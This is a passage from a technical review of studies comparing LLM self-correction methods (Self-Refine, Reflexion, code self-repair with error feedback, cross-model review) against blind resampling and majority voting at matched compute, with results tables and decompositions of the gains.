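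Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) designed *Reflexion* for agents that take many steps. When a trial fails, the model writes a short account of what went wrong. The next trial starts from the beginning, with up to three of these accounts in the prompt. Success rose by 22 points on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text game, and by 20 points on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The method needs a signal that a trial has failed, and on HotPotQA that signal came from comparing the answer with the correct one. Shinn and colleagues report that agents retrying on the same signal, but without a memory of earlier trials, never solved a question they had first failed.

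### The answer key, the prompt and the budget

If an answer key is used to stop the retry loop as soon as the answer is right, revision can correct errors but can't spoil a right answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction with and without a key in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, and its accuracy fell to 74.7% and 41.8% after two rounds of self-correction. GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy on both tests without the key.

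*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* points out that an answer key is especially helpful on multiple-choice questions, because a model that never repeats a rejected option will reach the right one by elimination. Shinn and colleagues described reflection as a "semantic" gradient that gives the agent a concrete direction for improvement, but blind retries on the self-verification study's puzzles kept most of the gain without that direction.

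Huang and colleagues traced another gain to an incomplete first prompt. One Self-Refine task is to write text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but in the feedback step the model had to identify any that were missing. Revision then raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the researchers asked for all the concepts in the first prompt, the first answer covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

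*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) limited each method to about 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Within that limit, a vote over repeated samples could use 20 answers, while Reflexion could make ten attempts and nine reflections. The vote generally won on four of five question sets and did about as well as the other methods on the fifth, HotPotQA. Reflexion was consistently the worst of the three methods in the main comparison. Tree-of-Thoughts, in which the model grades partial solutions and extends the promising ones, beat the vote by a wide margin on the Game of 24 with GPT-4 but lost to it with GPT-3.5.

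### A vote at each method's own cost

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, objected that Wang and colleagues had used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals, so many of their differences could have been noise. The new experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. No method saw the correct answers. The seven methods were:

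- a single chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step and answers once;
- Plan-and-Solve, which asks for a plan before the solution;
- Self-Refine, with three rounds of critique and rewriting;
- Reflexion, which retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong;
- forced Reflexion, Mirzaei's variant, which always reflects and retries three times;
- Best-of-*N*, in which the model writes eight answers and then picks one;
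- multi-agent debate, the subject of a later section.

The two smaller models ran all seven methods, and the largest ran only the single chain, Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and Best-of-*N*, for a total of 36 comparisons.

Mirzaei counted every token that a method generated, including its critiques and reflections. For the baseline, each model wrote 16 independent answers per question. Repeatedly drawing *N* of the 16 and taking the most common answer gives the accuracy *V_N* of a vote of *N* and its average cost *c_N*. If a method costs *c* tokens, and the nearest measured votes on either side have *N* and *M* samples, the accuracy to beat is

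$$V(c)=V_N+\frac{c-c_N}{c_M-c_N}\,(V_M-V_N)$$

With the 1.5B model on GSM8K, for instance, a single sample scored 70.1% using 297 tokens, and a vote over 16 samples scored 80.9% using 4,749. Self-Refine scored 72.0% using 1,784 tokens, 6.3 points below the 78.3% that a vote would have scored with the same number of tokens.

No method was reliably better than the vote in the 36 comparisons. In ten comparisons the method was reliably worse, after a correction for testing several methods in the same setting, and the other 26 showed no reliable difference. All ten losses came from the three methods below, in which the model must inspect its own work. The table gives their difference from the vote in percentage points, with an asterisk where the loss was reliable.

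| Model and benchmark | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Best-of-*N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7* |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0* | −8.1* |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7* | −5.3* | −4.9 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1* |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6* | −5.5* | −2.6 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3* | −10.1* | −2.4 |

Only the two largest losses, −14.1 and −10.1, remain statistically significant after a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons. The consistent direction is still informative, although the 18 results are not independent because methods tested in the same setting share questions and a baseline.

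In five of the six settings, Self-Refine's final accuracy was identical to that of a single chain of thought, at roughly five or six times the tokens. Three rounds of critique had no net effect on accuracy in those settings, and Self-Refine fell behind voting over repeated samples because it missed the gain from retrying. The scores alone can't show whether the model left its answers unchanged or spoiled as many as it fixed. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* found the second pattern in code generation, where critics invented flaws in working programs and the reviser then introduced real bugs. Forced Reflexion, which told the model after every attempt that its answer might be wrong, scored up to 4 points below a single chain.

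With ordinary Reflexion, the smallest model (1.5B) judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions and never retried, so the method amounted to a single chain of thought plus a short self-assessment. It still scored 3.9 points above the vote on GSM8K, a difference well within the noise. Mirzaei could tell that this was not evidence for reflection only because the experiment recorded how often the model retried. The 3B model retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions.

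Counting only generated tokens favoured the critique methods, because the long prompts they have to reread went uncounted. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response favoured the vote on MATH-500, because a vote can lose a few unfinished answers and still succeed. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 questions that every method had finished with the 7B model, Self-Refine's deficit shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer reliable. Best-of-*N* went from 2.4 points behind the vote to 2.7 points ahead, a reliable gain. The subset leaves out many of the longer and harder questions, so these findings don't overturn the main result, but they make it less secure at 7B.

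### Eight answers, counted or judged

Best-of-*N* also allows a cleaner test, because the experimenter can ignore the model's choice and take the most common of the same eight answers instead, so that only the selector changes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns, calculated from Mirzaei's percentages, give the number of questions on which only one of the two selectors was right.

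| Model and benchmark | One random sample | Model picks from eight | Vote of the same eight | Only the pick right | Only the vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 2 | 14 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 | 2 | 19 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 3 | 11 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 1 | 27 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 | 1 | 4 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 2 | 4 |

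Letting the 1.5B model choose was only slightly better than taking one sample at random, and letting the 3B model choose was worse than random on both benchmarks. The smallest model picked the first answer on the list about three-quarters of the time. A different judging prompt might reduce that bias, but Mirzaei tested only one.

At 7B, the vote's lead over the model's pick shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, mainly because the pick matched the vote more often. When only one of the two was right, it was still usually the vote, but at 7B this rests on only 11 questions. The model's pick would have to be right in more than half of such cases to beat the vote. Mirzaei cites other work in which a model of about this size, trained as a verifier, beat the vote.

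Using a larger model did not narrow the gap between rewriting and voting in the same way. On MATH-500, Self-Refine scored 6.3 points below the vote with both the smallest and the largest model, and forced Reflexion's gap grew from 9.0 points with the smallest to 10.1 with the largest.

### When the critique's text helped

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. In its method, Thought-ICS, the model writes its solution as a series of separate steps. It then checks the solution by writing up to five questions about it and answering each one without seeing the solution. If the model judges its answer wrong, it names the first faulty step. The program removes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the remaining steps.

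The researchers tested two versions of this loop. In one, the model continues from the cut with no mention of the failed attempt. In the other, its prompt also includes its notes from the check and its account of the faulty step. The table shows the gain over the first answer in percentage points, pooled over 540 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. The last column shows the gain from a vote of ten in a separate run, calculated from the accuracies Samanta and colleagues report for each test.

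| Model | Notes discarded | Notes carried forward | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | +3.1 | −0.4 | +13.0 |
| Llama 8B | +1.5 | +1.5 | +15.4 |
| Llama 70B | +3.0 | +3.9 | +5.7 |
| Qwen 7B | +1.1 | 0.0 | +7.8 |
| Qwen 14B | +2.2 | +1.9 | +3.9 |
| Qwen 32B | +1.5 | +3.7 | +5.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B | +8.1 | +15.9 | +5.9 |
| gpt-oss 120B | +12.0 | +22.2 | +5.0 |

For OpenAI's two open-weight reasoning models, the gpt-oss models, carrying the notes forward roughly doubled the gain, making it far larger than the gain from voting. For the other six models, the notes made little difference or did harm, and voting gained more than either version. The gpt-oss models were also much better at checking answers. The larger one flagged 85% of wrong first answers and accepted 96% of right ones, whereas Qwen 7B flagged only 35% of wrong ones.

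Thought-ICS and the vote of ten used different numbers of tokens. For gpt-oss, Thought-ICS generated 11,000 to 15,000 extra tokens per problem, enough for 20 or more additional first answers, so the vote used far fewer tokens. For most of the other models, the vote used more.

The gpt-oss models normally reason at length before answering, but here they had to skip that stage so that all their working would be visible. Their first answers averaged about 540 tokens, while their checks ran to 10,000 or more. The models may have done much of their usual reasoning during the check, and the notes then passed on the results. The gains fit this explanation, since the larger model rose from 28% to 83% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only from 82% to 86% on commonsense questions. Self-Refine started from the same first answers and reached 78% on AIME, so it too could produce large gains without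 an answer key. Letting the model reason at length before its first answer would show how much of the gain depends on criticising an earlier attempt.

The two versions differ in more than the diagnosis, because the carried notes also show that an earlier attempt failed. Samanta and colleagues did not run a placebo, such as notes from another problem, so the doubling is the combined effect of the verdict, the diagnosis and the extra text.

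### Memory of failure against a fresh start

Reflexion was designed to help agents learn from failed trials, which mathematics problems test only indirectly. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, using three 2026 models on MiniWoB, a collection of small web tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each agent got up to six trials and stopped at its first success. All methods shared the same first trial. After a failure, the baseline agent started again with no memory of earlier trials.

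The memory methods were Reflexion and two later ones, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, which keep a running record of lessons. The researchers adapted the later two to learn from failures within a single task. They also tested their own method, VEX², which lists alternative plans after each failure and divides the remaining trials among them. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Task and model | Fresh retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE | VEX² |
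|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 45.0 | 58.0 |

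None of the three existing methods beat a fresh retry in all six settings. Reflexion did better than a retry in four, including a clear gain of 16 points with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, and worse in both settings with GLM-4.7-FlashX. These comparisons match the number of trials but not the number of tokens, so the memory methods sometimes did worse even though they used extra computation to write their lessons. VEX² was ahead in all six settings, though its lead with GLM-4.7-FlashX was within the noise. Text about past failures can therefore improve on a fresh retry, depending on how the agent uses it.

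Bai, Miao and colleagues also repeated Reflexion's HotPotQA test with GPT-4o-mini. The agent's score rose from 36% to 50% over five trials without any memory, and to 49% with reflections. Shinn and colleagues had found that retries without memory solved none of the failed questions, but the two studies used different models. If such retries generally recover as many questions as they did with GPT-4o-mini, most of the apparent gain from reflection comes from retrying.

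On AlfWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections solved 76.1% of the tasks, and the memory-free agent solved 74.6%. Despite the similar totals, the agent with reflections solved 15 tasks that the memory-free agent missed, and missed 13 that the memory-free agent solved. Reflections evidently changed what the agent tried, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The best agent, which solved 81.3%, had its reflections hidden before a randomly chosen quarter of the retries.

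### Tasks with no majority to count

The case for repeated sampling is strongest for small models on questions with a single short answer. Mirzaei's largest model had 7 billion parameters, and Samanta and colleagues' results for gpt-oss suggest that the ranking can reverse for models that check their work well. *VRL-Bench* used 2026 models, but they came from small, cheap product lines and were far from the year's strongest. An equal-cost test on frontier models would need to count the reasoning they do before their first answer.

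Critique may also be poorly suited to mathematics. Mirzaei notes that the answer to a mathematics problem is a single value, so a revision either keeps it or replaces it with another that may be wrong. An essay can improve in many small ways, and a critique can point to one of them without endangering the rest of the essay.

A majority vote also requires answers that are easy to compare, and two good essays are rarely identical. Mirzaei suggests that the practical alternative for such tasks is to take one draft at random, which self-criticism might well beat. That may be too weak a baseline, since a reward model or a person could choose the best of several drafts. In OpenAI's summary experiment, the best of eight fresh summaries did about as well as a rewrite based on the best of several critiques.

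In 2023, Madaan and colleagues ran a harder comparison, in which ChatGPT wrote four fresh outputs for each task and people compared them with one Self-Refine output. People preferred the refined output to all four, so even choosing the best fresh output would not have matched it. This is the best evidence in the original paper that refinement does more than add attempts. But the fresh outputs came from the initial prompt alone, while the refined one also benefited from a feedback prompt listing the qualities to look for. Huang and colleagues' concept-writing test shows how much such a list can help when it is included in the initial prompt.

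## Repairing failed programs: real error messages against placebos

It is easiest to separate the effect of a critique's content from the effect of a second attempt when the task is to write code. Running a test suite shows whether a program passes, so the experimenter doesn't need a vote or a judge to pick the final output. The same run produces a diagnosis, such as an input on which the program returned the wrong value. The experimenter can replace that diagnosis with empty phrases and keep the task, the failed program and the tests the same. Many of the critiques in Constitutional AI were wrong, but test output is accurate as long as the tests are right, so if it doesn't help a model, inaccurate feedback can't be the reason.

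*Self-repair*, which coding agents do routinely, means showing a model its failed program together with the test output and asking for a correction. Olausson and colleagues (2024), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, found that self-repair often did no better than additional independent samples, although feedback from human experts did improve repair at a matched budget. As İşcan points out, they mostly compared the whole package of feedback with the baseline. The error message may therefore be useless, or it may be useful but something else in the package cancels its effect.

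### Four kinds of retry

Verma tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks. Each model first wrote one program per task. If that program failed, the model got up to eight retries under one of four conditions:

- Blind resampling repeated the original request and added nothing.
- The placebo added the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect.
- Real feedback added the failed program and the test output, which gave the failing input, the expected value and the value that the program returned.
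- Reflection added the same material and told the model to explain the failure in words before rewriting.

The model retried only after a failed test, and the loop stopped at the first program that passed. The test suite provided the same pass/fail information and selected programs the same way in every condition, so the difference between real feedback and the placebo measures only what the diagnosis adds. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

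| Model size | First answer | Blind resampling | Placebo | Real feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

The 1.5B model's gain of 12.2 points with real feedback, mentioned earlier, becomes a loss of 6.1 points when the comparison is with blind resampling. The ladder of four conditions splits the gain like this:

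$$\underbrace{12.2}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{18.3}_{\text{retry}}\;\underbrace{-\;6.1}_{\text{exposure}}\;\underbrace{+\;0.0}_{\text{content}}$$

The model solved about 214 tasks at first, 260 with real feedback and 283 with blind resampling. For the 3B model, the retry effect was +18.0 points, the exposure effect −6.9 and the content effect +2.6. For the 7B model, these effects were +11.1, −1.8 and +0.8 points. The exposure losses of the two smaller models are statistically significant, but none of the three content effects is.

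Blind resampling also used the fewest tokens at every model size, partly because a loop that succeeds sooner stops sooner. The 1.5B model wrote 63,000 tokens with blind resampling, 129,000 with real feedback and 345,000 with reflection. At 7B, reflection scored 0.8 points higher than blind resampling, a difference well within the noise, and used 2.5 times as many tokens. Plain feedback used only slightly more tokens than blind resampling at that size (55,000 against 49,000).

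### Anchoring on the failed program

Verma proposes that a model does worse after seeing its own mistake because of *anchoring*: with a failed program in the prompt, the model tends to make small edits to it, whereas a fresh start can lead to a different approach. To test this, Verma compared the text of each attempt with the one before, using a score that approaches 1 as two programs share more matching text.

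Seeing the failed program raised the average similarity between a retry and the previous attempt by 0.30 to 0.38 at every model size. Under blind resampling, 2% to 14% of retries were near-copies of the previous attempt (similarity above 0.95), compared with 33% to 68% when the model saw its failed program. A near-copy of a wrong program is usually wrong too, so many of these retries were wasted.

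Real test output did not reduce anchoring to the failed program. For the 1.5B model, average similarity to that program was 0.83 with the placebo and 0.86 with real feedback. Reflection lowered similarity by 0.04 to 0.12 compared with real feedback, and at 3B and 7B it also performed best of the three conditions that showed the failed program. This supports the anchoring explanation, but only weakly, because the three conditions tied exactly at 1.5B.

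Another possible explanation is that any extra code in the prompt distracts a small model. Verma put two solved programs for other tasks in front of the original request and found no significant change in first-answer accuracy. But a retry prompt contains a failed program for the same task, so this control changes several things at once. A closer control would replace the failed program with an empty code skeleton, like the blank drafts that Ning, Li and Yu used.

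The loss from exposure shrank as models got better at the tasks. Verma repeated the experiment with uncompressed weights and with DeepSeek-Coder, a model family from another laboratory, and found a correlation of 0.96 between first-answer accuracy and the change from blind resampling to the placebo. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because a weak model fails more tasks at first and so has more retries to lose. The last column below corrects for this by dividing the loss by the share of tasks the model failed at first.

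| Model | First answer, % | Loss from exposure, points | Loss per 100 failed first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 20.1 | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5B, compressed | 56.6 | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8 | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 60.8 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9 | 1.9 | 7 |

After the correction, the four smaller configurations show no trend, even though their first-answer accuracy ranges from 20% to 60%. The two largest models still lose less. Verma suggests that they copy about as much as the smaller ones but have better failed programs to copy from. This is a reasonable guess, but two models are weak evidence for it.

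### Error facts that beat a placebo

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, only on hard cases. A case is one model paired with one task, and it counted as hard if none of eight stored attempts had passed the public tests. The 290 hard cases came from MBPP+ and a similar benchmark, HumanEval+. Each condition allowed four new outputs. A case counted as solved only if one of these passed both the public tests and a second set that never appeared in any prompt.

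| Added to the task in the prompt | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Notice of failure | 23 |
| Failed tests | 15 |
| Failed program and notice | 8 |
| Failed program, notice and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Failed program, notice and failed tests | 26 |

Verma's placebo differs from blind resampling by including both the failed program and a statement that it failed. İşcan's follow-up helps interpret Verma's result because it tested a failure notice alone, which read "Your solution failed the tests. Write a corrected, different solution." In İşcan's cases, the notice alone led to a net loss of 3 solutions, too few to distinguish from chance, and adding the failed program led to a loss of 15 more. Most of the loss therefore appeared when the program was added, but the program also nearly tripled the prompt's length, so the experiment can't show whether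 its content or the added length was responsible.

When the model could see the failed program, real test facts clearly helped more than generic bullet points. It solved 22 cases only with the real facts, 7 only with the bullet points, and 4 with either. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a small model can use an error message.

The table also includes a fourth condition that the ladder lacks, in which the model gets the diagnosis without the failed program. Adding only the failed program lowers the count from 26 cases to 11, and adding only the real facts lowers it from 26 to 15. With both, the count is 26 again. Each does harm alone, presumably because a list of wrong outputs means little without the program that produced them.

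Blind resampling and feedback that showed the model its program with the failed tests each solved 26 cases, but each solved 20 that the other did not. Running both would have solved 46, but with eight outputs per case instead of four, and İşcan did not test eight blind outputs. After two outputs, the feedback condition had solved 17 cases and blind resampling only 8. Later blind draws are no more likely to succeed than earlier ones, so part of that gap must be luck, but feedback may well do better when an operator can make only one or two retries.

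### The later null result

İşcan's next study, *Form, Not Content?*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It gave a 1.5B model 40 hard tasks and delivered the error information through a learned controller. The controller sorted errors into types, estimated how serious each was, and chose one of six repair actions for the prompt. The placebo kept the task and the layout but removed the error facts. A shuffled condition used error facts from another task, and the baseline was the same controller with its learning switched off. Each condition again had four outputs per task.

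The model solved 12 tasks with the placebo, 10 with real error content, 8 with shuffled content and 7 in the baseline condition. İşcan also trained a small adapter (a set of added weights) on 1,964 examples of tasks with their errors, to put the error content into the model's weights. The model solved 8 tasks both with this adapter and without it, and 10 with an adapter trained on the same errors shuffled between tasks. İşcan had decided in advance to credit the error content only if it beat both the baseline and the placebo, which it did in neither experiment.

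The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the first, real facts beat the placebo by 15 cases in 290, about 5%. The same advantage would be two tasks in 40, but the second study had the power to detect only a lead of five or more. In that study the placebo led by two, a result that rests on six tasks where one condition succeeded and the other failed. With so few, chance alone would typically move the net result by two or three. İşcan did not test for equivalence and warns against reading the result as proof that content has no effect.

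The feedback itself also differed. The models in the first study read the failed tests directly, while in the second they read whatever the controller made of the errors, which may have lost the useful detail. The scoring differed too, since *Form, Not Content?* used only public tests, but this probably doesn't explain the reversal. On public tests alone, real facts in the first study would have beaten the placebo by 35 cases to 15. (Blind resampling would have beaten both, with 42.)

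İşcan's own follow-ups did not repeat the first result, which is a better reason to doubt its size. On 60 hard cases outside the main sample, the placebo beat real feedback by two. An after-the-fact analysis had suggested that feedback did best on near misses, where a stored attempt already passed at least a third of the public tests. İşcan then ran 69 such cases with fresh outputs. Real feedback beat blind resampling by six and the placebo by one, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

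The original advantage is also compatible with Verma's null result. Verma's 1.5B model failed 164 tasks at first. Solving an extra 5% of those would add about 2.2 points to the score on the full benchmark, and Verma's test could not distinguish even the 3B model's 2.6-point content effect from chance. Real error messages probably help a small model that is already shown its failed program, by a few cases in a hundred, but no condition in any of these experiments reliably beat asking the question again.

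### A feedback loop without the feedback

All of this assumes the tests are right, which is harder to ensure when a model writes them. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write tests for programming problems. A useful test exposes faulty programs but lets correct ones pass, so they scored each set of tests by the share of real faulty submissions it caught and discarded any test on which several accepted programs gave different results.

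A simple method that altered existing tests seemed to gain about 12 points over a single model call when one accepted program supplied the right answers. Checking against the other accepted programs as well cut the gain to about 2 points. Many of the alterations had produced inputs that the problem did not allow, so the faults they seemed to expose were often not real. Blind resampling with the same number of candidate tests did 6 to 11 points better than the altered tests.

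Liang and colleagues then tested a three-round loop. After each round, the model was shown which of its tests had caught which faulty programs, with the programs identified only by code numbers. The placebo loop kept the same prompts, amount of history and counts of programs caught, but scrambled which test had caught which program. The baseline was blind resampling with the same number of candidate tests. The table gives differences in percentage points for two models, first on 114 problems and then on 138 others.

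| Difference | 7B model, first set | 9B model, first set | 7B model, second set | 9B model, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo loop minus blind resampling | −6.24 | +3.23 | −11.39 | +4.47 |
| Real loop minus placebo loop | +0.13 | −0.50 | +1.99 | +0.28 |

In the first set, the loop with real feedback lowered the 7B model's score by 6.11 points and raised the 9B model's by 2.73, and the scrambled placebo loop produced nearly the same changes. The changes therefore came from the format of the loop or from the counts, which the placebo kept. Without the placebo, a researcher could have attributed them to the feedback itself. The 7B model lost tests because it broke the required output format more often in the longer interaction. The effect of exposure to the loop changed sign between two models of similar size, so a researcher can't measure it on one model and assume it for another.

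The 1.99-point difference on the second set is the only sign that accurate feedback helped. Before running the models, the researchers had decided that a difference of 2 points would be large enough to matter. The 95% interval ran from 0.08 to 3.88, so the true difference could be above or below that threshold. The real loop had also produced slightly more usable tests, and when the researchers equalised that number afterwards, the difference became −0.30. They designed the placebo only after seeing the real loop's results on the first set, and they relaxed the entry rule for the second set when too few problems qualified. They consider it unresolved whether accurate feedback helps.

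### Agents that repeat a failed call

When an agent makes a faulty tool call, such as leaving out a required argument, the software running it usually adds the call and the error message to the transcript and lets the model continue. *Feedback That Backfires* measured how this affects the chance that the model repeats the call, in six models with 0.1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

Every model became more likely to make the failed call after the transcript recorded its failure. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the attempt.

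To find the cause, the study replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the runtime had recorded the call. If *π* is the model's probability of writing the failed call, the total change splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{error}}}{\pi_{\text{before}}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{neutral}}}{\pi_{\text{before}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{error}}}{\pi_{\text{neutral}}}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of having the call in the transcript, and the second is the effect of the failure message. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the total of 13.9 consists of 9.9 from the call's presence and 4.0 from the message, although a message that worked as intended would make the second term negative. On average, presence accounts for 83% of the increase. In a second experiment, with failed Python programs and real interpreter output, the message discouraged repetition slightly, but the program's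 presence had a far larger effect.

A shorter error message, a longer one with a hint, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability of repetition. A message that quoted the failed call, as Python's error reports often do, made repetition more likely. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed most of the effect, and a note saying only that an attempt had failed worked at least as well as one with a diagnosis.

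That is direct evidence for the copying part of Verma's explanation, but it doesn't establish whether copying makes the models fail. In the study, Qwen2.5-0.5B also worked freely on 24 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or setting a reminder, with up to six steps for each.

| Treatment of a failed call | Tasks solved, % | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure, % |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in the transcript | 42 | 31 |
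| Kept, with an instruction not to repeat it | 58 | 24 |
| Replaced by a description | 33 | 16 |
| Deleted | 33 | 80 |
| Kept, with exact repeats blocked | 42 | 8 |

Blocking exact repeats cut repetition by three-quarters but did not help the model solve more tasks. Telling the model not to repeat itself raised the success rate without reliably reducing repetition, and the study does not establish why. With 24 tasks and such a small model, these results are only suggestive, but they do show that a model can stop copying its mistake and still fail to find a correct solution. İşcan treats anchoring as one of several possible explanations, along with distraction and the burden of a longer prompt.

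Deleting the failed call, which should amount to a blind retry, produced by far the most repetition. The agent always chose the likeliest next token, so the same prompt led to the same call. Blind retries need some randomness to work. Before the main experiment, Verma found that retries without randomness returned identical programs, and therefore sampled all retries with moderate randomness.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

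Verma's models had at most 7 billion parameters and İşcan's at most 1.5 billion, and each task called for a single short function. Larger models may read error messages better, especially after reinforcement learning on test results. The exposure loss also shrank in Verma's two largest models, which suggests that self-repair could overtake blind resampling somewhere above 7 billion parameters.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of self-repair with five independent samples on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Self-repair matched or beat resampling for the three stronger models but did worse for a model with 8 billion parameters. Llama 4 Scout, for example, solved 89.6% of the problems with repair and 86.0% with resampling. Repair also used between 11% and 54% fewer tokens.

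The lead for Scout is about six problems. The repair condition always chose the most likely next token, while the resampling condition drew tokens at random, so the two differed even in their first attempts. Comparing only these two conditions also can't show whether the error message helped or whether strong models are just good at editing their own programs. A placebo condition that showed the model its failed program without the test output would distinguish these explanations.

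Starting over can lose useful progress on a long task, but hardly any on a ten-line function. An agent that fails to fix a bug in a large repository may still have found the right file and ruled out several causes, and a blind retry discards that work. But a long transcript also gives the agent more of its own mistakes to copy. *Feedback That Backfires* cites an analysis by Yang (2026) of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repository bugs. Treating an agent's retries as independent overestimated its chance of success within three tries by 17.4 points. Yang attributes this to failed attempts left in the context, though bugs that are hard on every attempt would also make retries fail together.

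The equivalent of blind resampling here is a control that restarts from a clean state. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) includes one in its tests on SWE-bench Verified, where the agents solve between 48% and 67% of the tasks unaided and may take up to 100 steps on each. A monitor stops runs that it expects to fail, and in the "cold restart" condition the agent starts over with no context from the stopped run. Comparing this with a restart that carries notes forward would measure how much the notes help, if both restarts get the same number of steps.

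## One model revising another model's draft

In most of the loops discussed so far, the model that wrote the first answer also revised it. Developers also pass drafts between models, often from a cheap model to a more capable one. The answer may improve because the second model is better at the task, in which case that model might have scored as well without seeing the draft, but developers describe the improvement as error correction.

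Ning and colleagues designed an experiment to test this. A *generator* writes a draft and a *reviewer* gives the final answer. They compared four conditions:

1. The generator answers alone, with score *x*₁.
2. The reviewer reads the question and the real draft, with an instruction to identify errors and give its own best answer. The score is *x*₂.
3. The reviewer answers the question directly, with no draft, and scores *x*₃.
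4. The reviewer gets the review instruction with an empty draft, which has the right format but no information about the question. The score is *x*₄.

The total gain then splits into three parts:

$$x_2-x_1=\underbrace{(x_3-x_1)}_{\text{re-solving}}+\underbrace{(x_4-x_3)}_{\text{scaffold}}+\underbrace{(x_2-x_4)}_{\text{content}}$$

In the first pair of models, Gemini Flash Lite wrote the drafts and GPT-5-mini reviewed them. On GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Flash Lite scored 61.6% alone. GPT-5-mini scored 79.3% with the real draft, 76.3% with no draft and 74.7% with an empty draft. Most of the apparent correction therefore came from GPT-5-mini re-solving the questions itself, which accounts for 14.6 of the 17.7 points gained. The scaffold accounts for −1.5 points and the draft's content for 4.5.

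In the second pair, GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts and Gemini Flash reviewed them. Ning and colleagues also used 451 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder test of expert knowledge, and 1,054 competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The last column shows the content effect when the two models swapped roles and the weaker one reviewed the drafts. All figures are percentage points, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant content effect.

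| Benchmark and pair | Total gain | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content | Content, roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, first | +17.7 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 | +14.6* |
| GPQA, second | +54.0 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 | +26.8* |
| HLE, first | +7.5 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| HLE, second | +26.2 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 | +12.0* |
| LiveCodeBench, first | +33.3 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1* | +3.2* |
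| LiveCodeBench, second | +49.6 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9* | +25.1* |

### What a null result on 198 questions can exclude

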